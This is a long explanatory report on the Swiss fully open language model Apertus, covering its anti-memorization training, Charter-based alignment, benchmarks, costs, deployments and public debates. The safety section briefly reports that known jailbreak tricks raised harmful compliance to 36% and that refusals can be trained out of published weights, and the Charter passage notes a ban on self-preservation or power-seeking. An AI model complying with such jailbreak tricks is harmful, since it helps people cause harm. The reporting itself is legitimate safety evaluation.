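Apertus skipped 2% of tokens, so a passage of 500 tokens has about ten gaps. To recite the passage, the model has to fill each gap from its general knowledge of language. If it has an 80% chance of filling each gap correctly, it will fill all ten correctly about 11% of the time. If the chance is 50%, it will do so about once in a thousand tries.

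The program must skip the same tokens each time a passage recurs, or the model would eventually learn every token. It decides whether to skip a token by computing a number, called a hash, from the 50 tokens before it, so the same 50 tokens always give the same decision.

To test the method, the team planted passages from old public-domain books in the training data, between 1 and 128 times each. It gave the finished models the start of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. It scored the match with Rouge-L, the share of the original that reappears in the same order, with or without gaps. Unrelated book passages score about 0.18. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on those it had seen 128 times, so it had memorized almost nothing.

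Training without the Goldfish loss can give very different results. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and showed it 500 book passages 128 times each. When given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 8,000 without error for 248 of the 500. But that model was trained on only 83 billion tokens, so the repetitions were close together. In Apertus they were spread over trillions of tokens, which gives a model more time to forget. The comparison therefore does not show how much of Apertus's improvement is due to the Goldfish loss.

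Hernández-Cano and colleagues also describe a weakness in the method. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, and all 22 came from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these texts, with different line breaks and spacing. One changed token alters the hash and moves the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy what another leaves out. It could presumably memorize a recent bestseller or song in the same way if many sites have copied it. The Goldfish loss also doesn't stop a model from paraphrasing a text.

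### Training without a fixed end

Jaggi's own research dealt more with how the model learned. The learning rate, which is the step size in gradient descent, has to shrink towards the end of training so that the weights can settle. The standard cosine schedule lowers it along a curve that reaches its minimum at the last step, so developers have to choose the length of training in advance. If more computing time becomes available later, the learning rate is already too small to make good use of it.

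Apertus used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls only at the end. Others had proposed this schedule, and Alexander Hägele, Jaggi and colleagues studied it in 2024 as a way to train without fixing the length of the run beforehand. They also found that training works better when the final decay follows the curve 1 − √t, where t runs from 0 to 1 over the decay, than when it follows a straight line. With this curve, the learning rate halves in the first quarter of the decay.

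The team had planned to stop at 9 trillion tokens. It continued to 15 trillion without changing the schedule, and began the decay at 13.5 trillion. The schedule also let the team compare data mixtures by copying a half-trained small model and running a short decay on each candidate. These trials favoured web pages that a classifier had rated as educational. For 20 languages other than English, the team used FineWeb-2-HQ, a set of knowledge-rich pages selected by Bettina Messmer, Vinko Sabolčec and Jaggi. Later stages of training used more mathematics and code.

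Models usually improve sharply during learning-rate decay, and the smaller Apertus model did, but the 70-billion-parameter model's rate of improvement barely changed. The team suspects that the larger model's learning rate had been too low throughout training, but had no time to test other values at full scale.

Two other methods brought most of the gain in efficiency:

- AdEMAMix, by Matteo Pagliardini and colleagues, changes how training uses past gradients. The usual method, Adam, follows a running average of recent gradients. AdEMAMix adds a second average with a much longer memory. Andrei Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi later compared it with other optimizers (methods for updating the weights) and found that its advantage held up well as models and training runs grew.
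- xIELU, by Allen Hao Huang and Schlag, is an activation function, the bend that a network applies to its numbers between multiplications. Without one, a stack of these multiplications would amount to a single multiplication. For positive x, xIELU gives αx² + 0.5x. It uses a different curve for negative x, and each layer learns its own α for each side.

In trials with 1.5 billion weights, a standard model finished with a loss of 2.037. AdEMAMix alone lowered this to 2.002 and xIELU alone to 1.997, while the new schedule made almost no difference. With all the changes together, a 3-billion-weight model reached the standard version's final loss with 30 to 40% fewer tokens. The team then repeated the early part of the training of OLMo 2, a fully open American model. The Apertus recipe needed 46% fewer tokens at 1 billion weights and 30% fewer at 7 billion. Nobody trained a standard 70-billion-weight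 model for comparison, so the saving at that size is unknown.

### The Swiss AI Charter

After pretraining, the team trained Apertus on about four million example conversations, then adjusted it to produce better answers. For most questions, a better answer is more correct or more helpful, and an existing scoring model could rate that. Answers to political and moral questions are harder to rate, so the team wrote the Swiss AI Charter for them. Its eleven articles cover matters such as preventing harm, respectful communication, dealing openly with conflicts between values, and human control. Article 10 rules out any form of "self-preservation or power-seeking".

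To find out whether the public agreed, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, of whom about 140 passed an attention check. For each article, respondents said how far a chatbot should follow it. Among non-neutral answers, agreement ranged from 92.6% for the article on professional advice to 99.4% for those on response quality and sound reasoning.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues say the results give them confidence that the Charter captures shared Swiss values. Few respondents objected to any of the principles, but it would be hard to object to clear and accurate answers, and people in most countries would probably agree too. The respondents came from an online panel and a university laboratory, so they may not represent the country. They also judged principles rather than answers, and two people who both favour preventing harm can still want opposite replies to a question about assisted suicide.

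The Charter then had to become a training signal:

1. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted the training questions into controversial and uncontroversial ones. In a check against human labels it was right 73% of the time. The humans themselves agreed with each other in only 66% of pairs. The team then added questions from two other collections to the controversial group, which brought it to 72,698.
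2. Several Llama and Qwen models wrote answers, and Apertus wrote ten of its own to each question.
3. Qwen3-32B read the whole Charter with each answer and rated the answer from 1 to 9. It then compared the five best in pairs.
4. Apertus trained on the resulting scores and rankings.

Apertus was therefore trained on Swiss principles largely through the judgments of a Chinese model whose training data is not public. The team checked the judge by having Qwen3-32B make good answers progressively worse, then testing whether the judge could rank them. This shows that the judge can detect a bad answer, but not that it applies the Charter as a Swiss citizen would.

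The training method was QRPO, by Simon Matrenok and colleagues. It first converts each score into a rank, q: the share of Apertus's own ten answers that scored no higher. An answer that scores at least as well as nine of them has q = 0.9. Training then minimizes

(q − β log Z − β log(π/π₀))²

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability before this stage, and β controls how far the model may move. Z keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. It is normally too expensive to compute, but ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives the simple formula Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1). With β = 1, the error is zero when an answer ranked 0.9 has become 1.43 times as likely as before, and one ranked 0.1 only 0.64 times as likely. A smaller β pushes harder.

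DPO, the better-known alternative to QRPO, uses only which of two answers is preferable, not how good each one is. The two methods did about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the 70-billion-parameter one.

### Results at release

The table compares the 70-billion Apertus, after post-training, with OLMo 2 and two open-weight models of about its own size. All figures are percentages.

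| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, English (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge, 15 languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Regional knowledge, 44 languages | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
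| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 75.2 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 86.3 |

Apertus scored higher than OLMo 2 on the multilingual and Swiss questions but lower in English, in mathematics and at following instructions, although OLMo 2 has less than half as many weights. Llama scored higher than both on every row, including the one about Switzerland. The team's claim that Apertus rivals or surpasses open-weight models holds for some tests, mainly those of the models before post-training. The 70-billion-parameter model had the best score on XCOPA, a multilingual test of cause and effect. The team attributes the weakness in mathematics and code to a missing training stage, since most competitors were also trained on problems whose answers a program can check.

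The 8-billion-parameter model scored 60.9% on MMLU and 63.1% on the Swiss questions, unusually close to the larger model's scores. This fits the suspicion that the larger model's learning rate was too low.

Apertus did best in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has about 60,000 speakers. When translating into German from Sursilvan, a written variety of Romansh, Apertus scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama scored 28.0. When translating into Sursilvan, Apertus scored 15.2 and Llama 11.9, so neither model wrote it well.

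The safety results were mixed. Apertus produced very little toxic text unprompted. On HarmBench, which tests whether models will help with crimes, weapons and other harms, the 70-billion-parameter model complied with 10% of direct requests but 36% of those that used known tricks to get round a refusal. That was worse than most fully open models and similar to Llama. The team did not try to make Apertus resist such tricks, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. It left this protection to whoever runs the model as a service. The team also tested the model manually on topics including weapons and medical disinformation, and found room for improvement but nothing that it thought should delay the release.

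### GPU hours and cost

The main run of the 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 million GPU hours on Alps, using 2,048 GPUs at first and 4,096 later. That figure leaves out crashes, early slowdowns and experiments. It agrees with the measured speed of 723 tokens a second per GPU, at which processing 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million GPU hours. The team estimates that repeating the run, with normal interruptions, would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which at the Swiss centre comes from hydropower.

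The main run would have cost 12 to 18 million dollars, assuming a rental price of 2 to 3 dollars per GPU hour and excluding salaries and the smaller model. The project did not pay this because it received its time on a public machine.

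## Jaggi's argument for open public AI and its test in use, 2025 to 2026

Jaggi gave the fullest account of the reasons for Apertus in an interview with the Swiss IT company ti&m in the first half of 2026. He called commercial systems such as Claude and ChatGPT black boxes developed behind closed doors. He said Apertus may be less powerful, but outsiders can trace how the team made it. An organisation can also run it on its own machines, keep control of its data and avoid depending on American or Chinese providers. For these reasons, Jaggi considers it well suited to sensitive public-sector work.

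Only part of this is an argument for Apertus in particular. A canton or a hospital needs only the weights to run a model privately, so DeepSeek or Llama would also work. Jaggi more or less grants this. He told ti&m that Apertus is the same as an open-weight model in accessibility, adaptability and practical use. A fully open model also lets users find out what it learned from. In EPFL's *Switzerland and AI* (2025), Jaggi explained that this matters because models inherit all their strengths and weaknesses from their training data. Publishing the data does not remove the weaknesses, though. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reported that Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems.

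Jaggi told ti&m that aligning AI systems with human values is still a major problem, and that individual companies should not settle it because AI affects everyone. He wants a public discussion of the risks of AI and how they arise, and hopes Apertus will contribute to it. In Qorus' *Switzerland and AI* (2026), he described the abilities of current AI as "jagged", meaning superhuman in areas such as mathematics and software engineering but sometimes poor at things people find easy. He therefore wants developers and users to measure these abilities carefully as models change, and to find practical ways for people to oversee them. An English-language search found no statement by Jaggi on catastrophic risk, pauses in AI development or regulation.

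When DeepSeek's open-weight model shook the industry in early 2025, Jaggi called the news encouraging for Europe. He took it as a sign that a high-quality model does not require the resources of a big multinational. But DeepSeek does not disclose its training data, so nobody outside the company can tell how well its methods would work on text collected in line with opt-outs. Apertus, the Swiss model, also needed more computing than EPFL had expected in the article that quoted Jaggi on DeepSeek. The estimate was about three million GPU hours, and the main run of the larger version took twice that.

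Computing power is scarce, and Jaggi proposes sharing it. He told ti&m that open projects need more international collaboration, for example in using expensive GPUs efficiently. He did not say whether countries should pay for one machine together or train models across several machines, a method he studied in his early research. Swissinfo's *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty* (2025) describes a related proposal by others, "Airbus for AI", in which countries would build models jointly, as European states did with aircraft.

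Joshua Tan, one of the people behind that plan, also runs a small example of sharing, the Public AI Inference Utility, which lets anyone use Apertus free on computing power donated by, among others, national programmes in Australia, Germany and Singapore. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, point out that going further is politically difficult because somebody has to persuade voters to pay for a model that serves the whole world. The donations are also weak evidence that governments would share a training run, since running a finished model costs far less than training one.

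### How far behind is Apertus?

Jaggi told ti&m that open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by only a few months, and that fully open models trail the open-weight ones by a few months more, or perhaps a year in total. But Federico Magnolfi estimated in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best US models when it came out. Magnolfi heads language processing at Artificialy, a company in the canton of Ticino that builds on Apertus.

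Jaggi is right about open-weight models. As of late 2026, the best of them, which are Chinese, are some months behind the closed frontier. The second gap is larger than he suggests, at least for Apertus, and Magnolfi's estimate looks more accurate. Qwen2.5 72B, which Alibaba released in September 2024, and Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released that December, both beat the 70-billion-parameter Apertus on most tests at its release in September 2025. Apertus therefore trailed open-weight models of its own size that were nine to twelve months old, and those were not the strongest models of their day.

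Sanders and Schneier arrive at an even longer gap. They compare Apertus's MMLU score of 69.6% with more than 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and put Apertus roughly level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022. A single exam is a crude way to date a model, and Apertus is much better than GPT-3.5 at reading long texts. Other fully open models were closer to the frontier. OLMo 3, from the American institute Ai2, scored higher than Apertus with less than half as many weights. Jaggi's "few months" may be more accurate for the best fully open models than for his own.

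Sanders and Schneier suggest that a user might still prefer Apertus to GPT-5 on about one answer in three. They infer this from an analysis in which people preferred models with a 20% higher score on knowledge tests only 67% of the time. But the 67% seems to count pairs of models. If so, it measures how often test scores predict which model people like better overall, not how often the less popular model writes the better answer.

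### Apertus 1.5 and the plans for 2.0

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026). It kept the design of the first version and continued the pretraining, with 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. In the model card, the Swiss AI Initiative lists these changes:

- The model accepts images and audio as well as text, though it still answers only in text.
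- It can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. Audio uses 40 tokens a second, so that is enough for about 109 minutes of sound.
- Developers can switch on a thinking mode, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. It cannot call outside tools, such as a search engine, in this mode.
- It follows instructions better and, with thinking switched off, makes better use of tools.

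In EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Jaggi described the release as an update based on feedback about the first version, not an entirely new model. Tool use matters because Jaggi does not plan to keep the model's knowledge fully up to date by retraining. He told ti&m that modern systems can look up recent facts on the web.

In June the team had also released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models. They demonstrate distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Both make a model easier to run on modest hardware.

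Jaggi told ti&m that Apertus 2.0, a new model, would appear towards the end of 2026. Schlag (2026) also said "later this year" in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a set of slides from May. By September the official roadmap gave 2027, according to Swissinfo, and in mid-October the Swiss AI Initiative still listed 1.5 as the newest version. The later date is more likely to be right.

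Jaggi says Apertus 2.0 will be a mixture of experts, a design in which parts of the network are divided into many smaller networks, the experts, and a selector sends each token to only a few of them. Schlag promises in slides a model up to ten times as large as the first Apertus at the same deployment cost. This is plausible for the amount of calculation, since a model with 700 billion weights that uses only 70 billion for each token would need about as much arithmetic per token as the current model.

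The machine still has to hold all the experts in memory, because the selector might pick any of them. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes and 700 billion take up 1,400. A large cloud service can spread the cost of that memory over thousands of users, but a canton with one server can't, and that is the sort of user Jaggi has in mind when he recommends self-hosting. Schlag's slides also propose distilling small models from the large one, which would probably help such users more than 2.0 itself.

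### Downloads and users

Schlag counted 1.8 million downloads by the end of 2025. Swissinfo reported more than four million in September 2026, and its article *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* reported more than six million in late October. Neither article explains the rapid rise. Downloads are a poor measure of use because an automated system may fetch the same files many times. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus user community, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions.

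The canton of Ticino is the clearest case of a public body relying on the model. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) describes how the company Artificialy adapted the 8-billion-parameter version to translate administrative documents on the canton's own systems. The migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and cannot casually send them to a foreign company. Damiano Binaghi, Artificialy's head of deep learning, told Swissinfo that the company often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages, adding, "We're not doing charity." Artificialy bases this preference on internal tests and sells the resulting product, but one would expect a model trained on so much non-English text to translate well.

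The list of users Jaggi gave ti&m needs one correction. He said the City of Zurich was running a pilot and gave the web address of a version of ZüriCityGPT, but the digital agency Liip runs that chatbot and calls it its own reference system (Liip, 2026). Liip also told Swissinfo that it had not yet used Apertus in any client project.

AI Singapore, a government programme, chose Apertus as the basis for one version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that researchers sometimes need to know exactly which data went into a model. Fully open models make this possible, which is the advantage Jaggi claims for them. AI Singapore also builds other versions of SEA-LION on models from Google and Alibaba, whose data it cannot inspect, so openness is only one of its criteria.

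Current AI, an international partnership for public-interest AI, built an experimental chatbot, Alpha Chat, on Apertus. According to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, the partnership compared open models on the origin of their data, openness, governance and languages. Jaggi welcomed the project as a step towards public-interest AI that no single company or country owns.

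The partnership with Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, could do more to improve the model itself. Since September 2026, users of Proton's assistant, Lumo, have been able to choose Apertus 1.5. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*, explains that commercial developers improve their models with feedback from millions of users, while academic teams usually have none. When a canton hosts the model itself and keeps its conversations private, the Apertus team cannot learn from them either. Lumo's users can now choose to send anonymized feedback on individual answers, which Jaggi expects to show where the model needs to be more useful and more robust. People who volunteer feedback may not be typical users, but the team previously had no such data.

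### Eight months in a city chatbot

Liip's tests are the most detailed public record of Apertus in everyday use. ZüriCityGPT answers questions about Zurich by finding relevant pages of the city's website and giving them to a language model. Liip ran the main version on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a second version on Apertus 1.0 70B, with the same search software and pages. It collected about 39,000 conversations on the main version and 3,400 on the Apertus version.

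| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Apertus 1.0 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 81% | 82% |
| Good answers | 72% | 55% |
| Faithfulness to the sources | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Both models usually gave an acceptable answer, but Apertus gave fewer good ones, and its answers were longer and less faithful to its sources. GPT-4o-mini is a low bar for comparison, since OpenAI released it in July 2024 as a small, cheap model. Apertus did win some comparisons. When asked about the rules at Zurich's waste dump, it gave a detailed answer with phone numbers and sources, while GPT-4o-mini replied that it could not provide specific rules.

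Liip acknowledges that its figures are limited because they come from different users asking different questions over several months. It reports that the share of good answers from Apertus rose from 59% in October 2025 to 63% in June 2026, and concludes that the gap is narrowing. With around 400 conversations a month, a four-point rise could easily be chance.

Josef Kruckenberg, who heads generative AI projects at Liip, told Swissinfo that version 1.5 gives more useful answers, follows instructions better and more often declines to answer when it lacks information. It still lags in faithfulness, which Liip considers the most important measure. Part of the lag may come from how faithfulness is measured. Liip found that evasive answers score low even though they invent nothing, so a more cautious model could lose some points for being cautious.

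Kruckenberg also blames the software around the model for some mistakes. Apertus once gave Zurich's population as of 2013, partly because the search step failed to pick the latest source. But GPT-4o-mini gave the current figure in Liip's comparison, so better search would probably not close the whole gap.

### "Unusable"

Within weeks of the first release, some users called Apertus "unusable" and complained that it got basic questions wrong. Lavrovsky replied in Swissinfo that Apertus is a foundation for others to adapt and that the team never designed it to rival ChatGPT. Schlag likewise said at the release of 1.5 that Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models. Jaggi told the Swiss broadcaster RTS that there are two benchmarks, performance and trust, and that the team tries to earn trust through complete transparency.

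The reply works for Artificialy, which took the small model and trained it for one job. It is less convincing for a chatbot like Lumo, where users can switch to another model if they dislike an answer. Eamonn Maguire, Proton's director of AI, says that having one's own AI isn't enough and that people will use it only if it is competitive. Schlag seems to agree, since his slides list narrowing the gap with the leading open-weight models as an aim of 2.0.

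### Public computing and foreign chips

Apertus takes up a large share of the computing time that Swiss researchers could use for other things. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that the first version used perhaps 10 million GPU hours, including experiments. The winners of the Swiss AI Initiative's third call for large projects received 8.5 million in total, according to the EPFL AI Center. Lavrovsky acknowledges that the allocation is debated. Jaggi, who sits on the committee that decides it, does not appear to have answered the criticism in public. A possible defence is that many teams can build on a finished model, as Fully Open Meditron did, but that depends on Apertus staying good enough to be worth building on.

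The team trained Apertus on chips from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government has shown that it may restrict their export. In January 2025 the Biden administration narrowed the list of countries with free access to the most advanced chips and left Switzerland off it. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Marcel Salathé, co-director of EPFL's AI Center, told Swissinfo that control over every level of the supply chain is "completely impossible" for a small country. But Thomas Schulthess, who directs the centre that runs Alps, said in Netzwoche that a country can be digitally sovereign without being autonomous.

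Schulthess's distinction is sound, because losing access to foreign models would do harm sooner than losing access to new chips. Bosselut warns that the companies behind ChatGPT or Claude could cut Switzerland off overnight. If Nvidia stopped selling to Switzerland, by contrast, the existing chips would keep working and everyone would keep their copy of Apertus. The damage would come a few years later, when the team needed newer machines. Alexander Ilic, who heads ETH Zurich's AI Center, expects Switzerland to need 20 to 100 times as much computing power within ten years. No reply from Jaggi about the chips was found.

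The Federal Chancellery, the Swiss government's staff office, told Swissinfo that sovereign AI needs continuing money and staff, and that open-source models offer no extra stability, because volunteers around the world maintain them. The second point misdescribes Apertus, which is developed by salaried researchers at two public universities. But the Chancellery is right to be concerned about who will maintain it. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that maintaining a model for civic use involves many tasks that don't lead to publications or count towards a permanent post.

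### Payment and political control

Sanders and Schneier support publicly built AI and regard Apertus as a large step towards it, but one of their criticisms is that the project does not pay the people whose writing it uses. Asked about data, Jaggi told ti&m that the team uses only publicly available text and respects websites' opt-outs. This addresses consent, at least for authors who know how to opt out and control the site their work is on, but not payment. Some commercial developers have begun to buy licences, so they could end up with better data than Apertus and a better answer to authors who want to be paid.

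Sanders and Schneier's other criticism is that Swiss taxpayers fund Apertus but elected bodies do not steer it, and they report that the scientists want to keep it that way. They contrast this with public water and electricity companies, which answer to political authorities. The criticism matters for Jaggi's view that companies should not settle questions of value alone, because with Apertus a group of university researchers settled them instead. The research team wrote the Charter, and about 140 usable survey responses supported it. Although the team publishes its principles, the public did not choose those principles.

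There are good reasons to keep politicians out of the daily running of a language model, since a government could pressure the team to change the model's answers on, say, immigration. The public could still decide the principles the model follows. The Swiss AI Initiative has said it intends to revise the Charter through a democratic process with broader participation. Jaggi's call for a public discussion is consistent with that plan, but no direct reply from him to Sanders and Schneier was found.

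### Weights that nobody can recall

The team cannot take back weights once it has published them, which is a problem even when no criminals are involved. If someone asks the team to delete personal data, it updates its data filters and leaves the data out of later versions. The Swiss AI Initiative provides no filter on the model's output. It advises users to replace their weights every six months but cannot make them do so.

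Deliberate misuse is the more serious worry. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* that open models such as Apertus could help defenders against faster and more autonomous cyberattacks, but that criminals can exploit the same abilities. A company that runs a closed model can block an abusive customer. Users who download Apertus 1.5 must tick a box to accept an acceptable use policy, but this is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

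The ti&m interviewer asked Jaggi what measures the team had in place to prevent abuse. His published answer covers false statements and human values, but not abuse. His 2023 argument for letting outsiders stress test Meditron partly answers the question, because defenders can examine an open model as thoroughly as attackers can. However, a defender who finds a flaw in published weights cannot repair the copies that attackers already have.

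For now, the best defence of releasing Apertus is that criminals can already download stronger open-weight models from China, so withholding it would prevent very little misuse. The team cannot count on that defence for Apertus 2.0 if it catches up with those models.
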